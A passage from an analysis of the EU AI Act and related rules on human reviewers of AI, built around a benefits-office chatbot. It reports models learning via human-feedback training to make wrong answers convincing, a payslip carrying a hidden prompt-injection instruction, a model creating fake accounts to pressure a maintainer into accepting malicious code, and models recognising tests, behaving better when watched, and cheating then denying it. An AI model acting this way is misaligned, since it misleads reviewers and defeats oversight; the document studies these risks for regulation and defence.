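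In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June at a central-banking forum in Portugal, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, called reliance on a human in the loop for every action of an agent "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider retaining overall accountability more important.

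The arithmetic supports them. If a bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, the checks take 833 hours, a full day's work for more than 100 people. Making one executive accountable for the whole process takes far less staff time, but the executive still has to find out whether it works. Checking a random 1% of actions would take about eight hours a day. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, that sample will contain no errors on 37% of days, and the executive would see a clean report even though about 100 errors went through. The bank could plant known errors among the agents' actions to measure how many its monitoring catches, as airports do with their screeners.

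## Whether the rules cover manipulation of reviewers

The AI Act has no rule specifically against manipulating reviewers. The closest is Article 5(1)(a), a general ban on manipulative and deceptive AI. It has applied since February 2025, but only to conduct that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Other articles cover parts of the problem, depending on who or what misleads the reviewer.

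Suppose the city adds a chatbot to its housing tool so that caseworkers can ask why the tool recommends a refusal. Manipulation could then come from four sources.

| Source | Example | Closest rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own output | The chatbot invents a reason for a wrong refusal, or flatters the caseworker for agreeing with it | Articles 5(1)(a) and 14 |
| The interface | One click accepts a refusal, but an override needs a 200-word justification | Article 14, and Article 5(1)(a) in serious cases |
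| An outsider | Someone hides instructions to the AI in an uploaded payslip | Article 15 |
| The employer | A manager circulates a list of the caseworkers who override most often | Article 26 |

In the European Commission's text, over-reliance is the only human weakness that Article 14 mentions, but over-reliance is not the problem when a caseworker asks the chatbot a sensible question and gets a false answer. The requirement that reviewers be able to interpret the output correctly is a better basis for a complaint. A provider has arguably failed that requirement if the chatbot regularly gives reasons unrelated to how the tool reached its result, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. However, the requirement doesn't bind providers of benefits tools until December 2027.

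### How training on approval can make wrong answers convincing

A language model can learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on human approval. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If the raters tend to overlook certain errors, the model can raise its score by making its errors harder to see.

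Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training. One small model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. People judged each model's output on 250 questions, both before and after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers about a passage, and could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

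The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their output more often and judged it less well.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of this kind of task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
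| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

In the first row, readers caught 59% of the wrong answers before the training and 35% afterwards. The comparison uses questions that the model got wrong both times, so harder questions don't explain the drop. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The programs became less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

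The result for programs is less surprising than the other two, because the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The models were also small and are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current products. But the time limits were generous compared with a busy caseworker's 90 seconds per file.

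A provider could recreate these conditions by using logs meant to support oversight to retrain the housing tool's chatbot on which explanations led caseworkers to accept a recommendation. This would reward explanations for being persuasive, whether or not they were true. Training on the outcomes of appeals or on files checked by an expert would be slower but safer.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (Danry et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 589 people judged news headlines with an AI's help. A wrong verdict increased belief in false headlines more when it came with a deceptive explanation. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive, so a caseworker benefits from asking whether the stated reason, if true, would justify the refusal. That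 check would not catch a relevant but false reason, such as a claim that the applicant received a bonus.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while a human or a language model tried to persuade them to choose particular answers. The model was more successful than humans who were paid to persuade, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied the persuasiveness of 19 models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

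Unlike the quiz takers and voters in these studies, reviewers have training and a file to consult. The studies show that models can persuade people of false claims, but they don't measure how often a caseworker looking at the payslip would be persuaded.

### Whether the ban protects a misled reviewer

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions are all met, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The European Commission explains the conditions in its guidelines on the Act's prohibitions, which it formally adopted in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

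The ban covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so it covers both the software company and the city. Unlike Article 14, it also covers tools exempt from the high-risk class, such as the one that flags inconsistent past decisions.

The Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added manipulative and deceptive techniques after amendments from the European Parliament. Without that change, the ban would probably not have covered the chatbot's invented reason, because the caseworker reads it consciously.

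Under the guidelines, false information can be a deceptive technique if it deceives people, even if no human intended it to. The European Commission mentions systems that learn to manipulate people because they can "game" training on human feedback, which is close to what Wen and colleagues observed.

But the guidelines make an allowance for systems that only "incidentally" present false information. A provider can rely on this allowance particularly if it has told users about the system's limits, built in safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive contexts such as health, education and elections. A hospital's dosing assistant would have trouble meeting the last criterion. Benefits decisions are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, and wrongly refusing someone benefits can be as serious as giving them the wrong exam grade.

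Much therefore depends on whether the chatbot's false reasons are occasional errors or a pattern that its training rewarded. An authority could look for a pattern by comparing the model before and after training, as Wen and colleagues did, but it would need the provider's earlier version of the model.

The technique must substantially reduce the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide differently than they otherwise would have. When a system affects a group, authorities should normally consider the group's average member, here presumably a trained caseworker with access to the file. The provider could argue that someone who was free to open the payslip could still make an informed decision. But the guidelines require only that the system be likely to distort decisions, which an experiment can test.

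This condition also separates manipulation from automation bias. If the caseworker would have signed the refusal without any explanation, the chatbot's false reason changed nothing and the ban does not apply. To test whether the explanations change decisions, the city could give some caseworkers only the recommendations and give others the chatbot's explanations too. Suppose the caseworkers without explanations accept 30% of wrong refusals and those with them accept 55%. The 25-point difference would be evidence of distortion, while the 30% accepted without explanations would be a matter for Article 14.

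The significant harm may fall on "another person", so it doesn't matter that the applicant never saw the chatbot. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A refusal that causes a family to lose its home would very probably count as significant, but one that the office corrects within a week might not.

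The guidelines disregard outside factors that a provider could not reasonably foresee or control. The provider might argue that the caseworker's signature was such a factor and broke the causal link, but it expects caseworkers to sign the tool's recommendations. The provider's argument would be stronger if the city had ignored clear instructions to check every stated reason against the file.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI can protect people from decisions made by a manipulated reviewer, but authorities have to prove a lot to enforce it. The European Commission wants the Act's prohibitions interpreted narrowly because they carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A chatbot that flatters caseworkers into somewhat less careful reviews would probably not be banned, even though many small errors could add up to considerable harm.

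### Screens that steer reviewers towards approval

At 40 words a minute, a 200-word justification takes five minutes to type. If a caseworker has 90 seconds per file, each override would use up the time for more than three other files. In the experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort.

The 200-word box technically permits the override that Article 14 requires, so the provider would argue that the override button is enough to comply. The applicant's lawyer would reply that the article requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", and that the box prevents this. The lawyer would have the better argument if the provider had data showing that overrides fell when it introduced the box.

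The EU's Digital Services Act also prohibits "dark patterns", designs that push users into choices they did not really intend, but only on online platforms. It doesn't cover an internal screen at a benefits office. The European Commission considers dark patterns an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act when they are likely to cause significant harm, so the worst cases could still be banned.

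A box for reasons isn't necessarily a dark pattern. Written reasons help prove that a person really decided, which Uber could not do in the Amsterdam case. The problem is that only reviewers who disagree have to spend time writing them. The provider could ask for a single sentence for each disagreement and for a random sample of acceptances. This would produce a more useful record and remove most of the incentive to click "accept".

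If the city itself turned the box on, the design duty in Article 14 would fit poorly because it binds the provider. The applicant would have to argue that the city had failed to give its caseworkers the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires.

### Tampering by outsiders

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It covers inputs designed to make the model err, as well as attacks on the training data. A payslip with an invisible instruction for the AI to recommend approval is such an input, so the provider would have to take appropriate measures against it.

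But Article 15 protects the AI system, not everything the reviewer relies on. If an intruder changed the figures in the city's separate income database, the housing tool could work perfectly while the caseworker checked its recommendation against false records. The same applies to the second gauge at the Yokkaichi column. Other laws may apply, such as the EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services, but their requirements don't depend on whether a source serves as the reviewer's check on an AI. An organisation that depends on such a source should protect it separately, so that one stolen password doesn't give an intruder access to both the AI and the source used to check it.

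An outsider can also target the reviewer directly, for example by using AI to imitate the manager's voice and tell the caseworker to approve a payment. The European Commission's guidelines list a similar scam, which uses a synthetic voice of a friend or relative, as an example of a deceptive technique. Article 5(1)(a) could therefore apply to whoever used the voice, but the AI Act is unlikely to deter someone already willing to commit fraud. Requiring caseworkers to call the manager back on a known number would help more.

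An outsider who manipulates a reviewer may be an AI system. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake accounts during a July 2026 test to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The maintainer had no part in the test and was not reviewing a high-risk AI system, so Article 14 could not have helped.

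### Employers who penalise overrides

Article 5(1)(a) covers only techniques that an AI system deploys, so it does not cover a manager who circulates a list of frequent overriders. It might apply if the city had the housing tool display the warning, for example by telling caseworkers as they click "override" that their override rate is above the office average. But an accurate figure isn't deceptive, so an authority would have to show that the display was manipulative and not just unwelcome.

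Article 26 is a better fit because it requires reviewers to have authority, and a caseworker who risks a bad appraisal for each override doesn't really have it. The argument is strong, but the article doesn't mention retaliation, and a city could reply that it must monitor overrides to find out who makes mistakes.

That reply is partly right, since some caseworkers do override too often. A fair employer would check the quality of a sample of both overrides and acceptances instead of counting overrides.

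Depending on the country, employment law may protect a caseworker whom the city punishes for an honest decision. The AI Act also extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That could help a caseworker who tells an authority about the list, but it does not protect them from punishment for the override itself.

### Rules for developers of general-purpose models

The housing tool's chatbot probably runs on a large general-purpose model from another company. Two sets of rules that apply to that company address deception or loss of control.

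The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute, its chapter on safety and security gives model providers one way to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers that follow it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, and must reduce any that are unacceptable.

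This could help the caseworker indirectly, since a model less inclined to manipulate should also produce fewer misleading explanations in a benefits office. But the code is addressed to the model's developer, which may know nothing about housing support. The software company that turns the model into a caseworker's assistant can undo the benefit by training it further on approvals. The code also has no procedure for the city or its caseworkers to complain about a misleading answer.

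The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model using deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). A model that deceived its developer's safety team could therefore trigger a report, but one that deceived a doctor at a hospital would not meet this definition.

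The hospital case might also qualify under SB 53 as a loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. It is unclear whether a model that persuaded doctors to approve fatal doses would meet that description, since the doctors could have refused at any time. Even if it did, the developer would report to the state only after the injury. Neither SB 53 nor the code directly protects a deployer's reviewer.

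### What the standards and frameworks offer

The draft European standard could fill some of these gaps. No heading in DIN's contents list mentions manipulation, but headings alone don't show everything the clauses cover. The two clauses on automation bias come under the broader title "Automation bias and human factors", and the clause on risk scenarios could require a provider to consider misleading explanations or pressure on reviewers. The clause on the independence of biometric reviewers might also protect them from pressure, though it applies only to biometrics.

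NIST's generative AI profile comes closest to covering the chatbot example. It warns that a model may invent logic or citations to justify its answer, which can mislead people into trusting the answer. An organisation that follows the profile therefore has a reason to test explanations as well as recommendations. For the housing tool, it could count how many of the chatbot's stated reasons match the file, separately for right and wrong recommendations. The reasons are dangerous if they are false in one group but equally fluent in both.

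### Systems that recognise tests

A conformity test is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it will in use. This is a reasonable assumption for a pressure sensor or a simple scoring model, which cannot distinguish a test from a real case. Advanced language models often can, or at least suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

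Recognising a test would be harmless if the model behaved the same way regardless. Suppose a chatbot gives misleading explanations in a share p of real cases. It recognises a share r of test cases, and in a share s of those it gives an honest explanation where it would otherwise have misled. The test will then find misleading explanations in this share of cases:

p × (1 − r × s)

With p at 10% and r at 0.96, the result depends almost entirely on s:

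| Share of recognised cases in which the model changes its behaviour (s) | Misleading explanations found in the test | Number in 500 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 26 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2 |

In the last row, the provider would find two misleading explanations in the test, and caseworkers would then see 50 in every 500 real cases. The rates for p and s are invented, and nobody outside the developer can easily obtain the real value of s. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but offering little or no estimate of how much this changes its behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. They did not report whether those choices made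 the model look safer or less safe.

The problem affects models from several developers. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated and that most would not admit it when asked, so asking the model does not solve the problem.

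Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. An assessor should therefore treat a failed test as good evidence, even if the chatbot misled people only because it thought nobody real was involved. Assessors should be more cautious about a passed test, particularly if the test looks nothing like a caseworker's daily work.

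The European Commission's guidelines already address the worst case, a system that detects an evaluation, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. They treat this as a deceptive technique, which Article 5(1)(a) may prohibit if significant harm is reasonably likely. But an authority would first have to discover that the system behaves differently in tests and in normal use.

Providers can make tests harder to recognise by using real past files, with their spelling mistakes and missing pages, and mixing them into ordinary work, as airports do when they insert images of fake threats into baggage scans. The city can also collect the chatbot's explanations for refusals that were later overturned on appeal and compare each one with the applicant's file. These explanations come from real cases, so they are better evidence than tests of how the chatbot behaves in use, but by then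 the applicants have already been wrongly refused.
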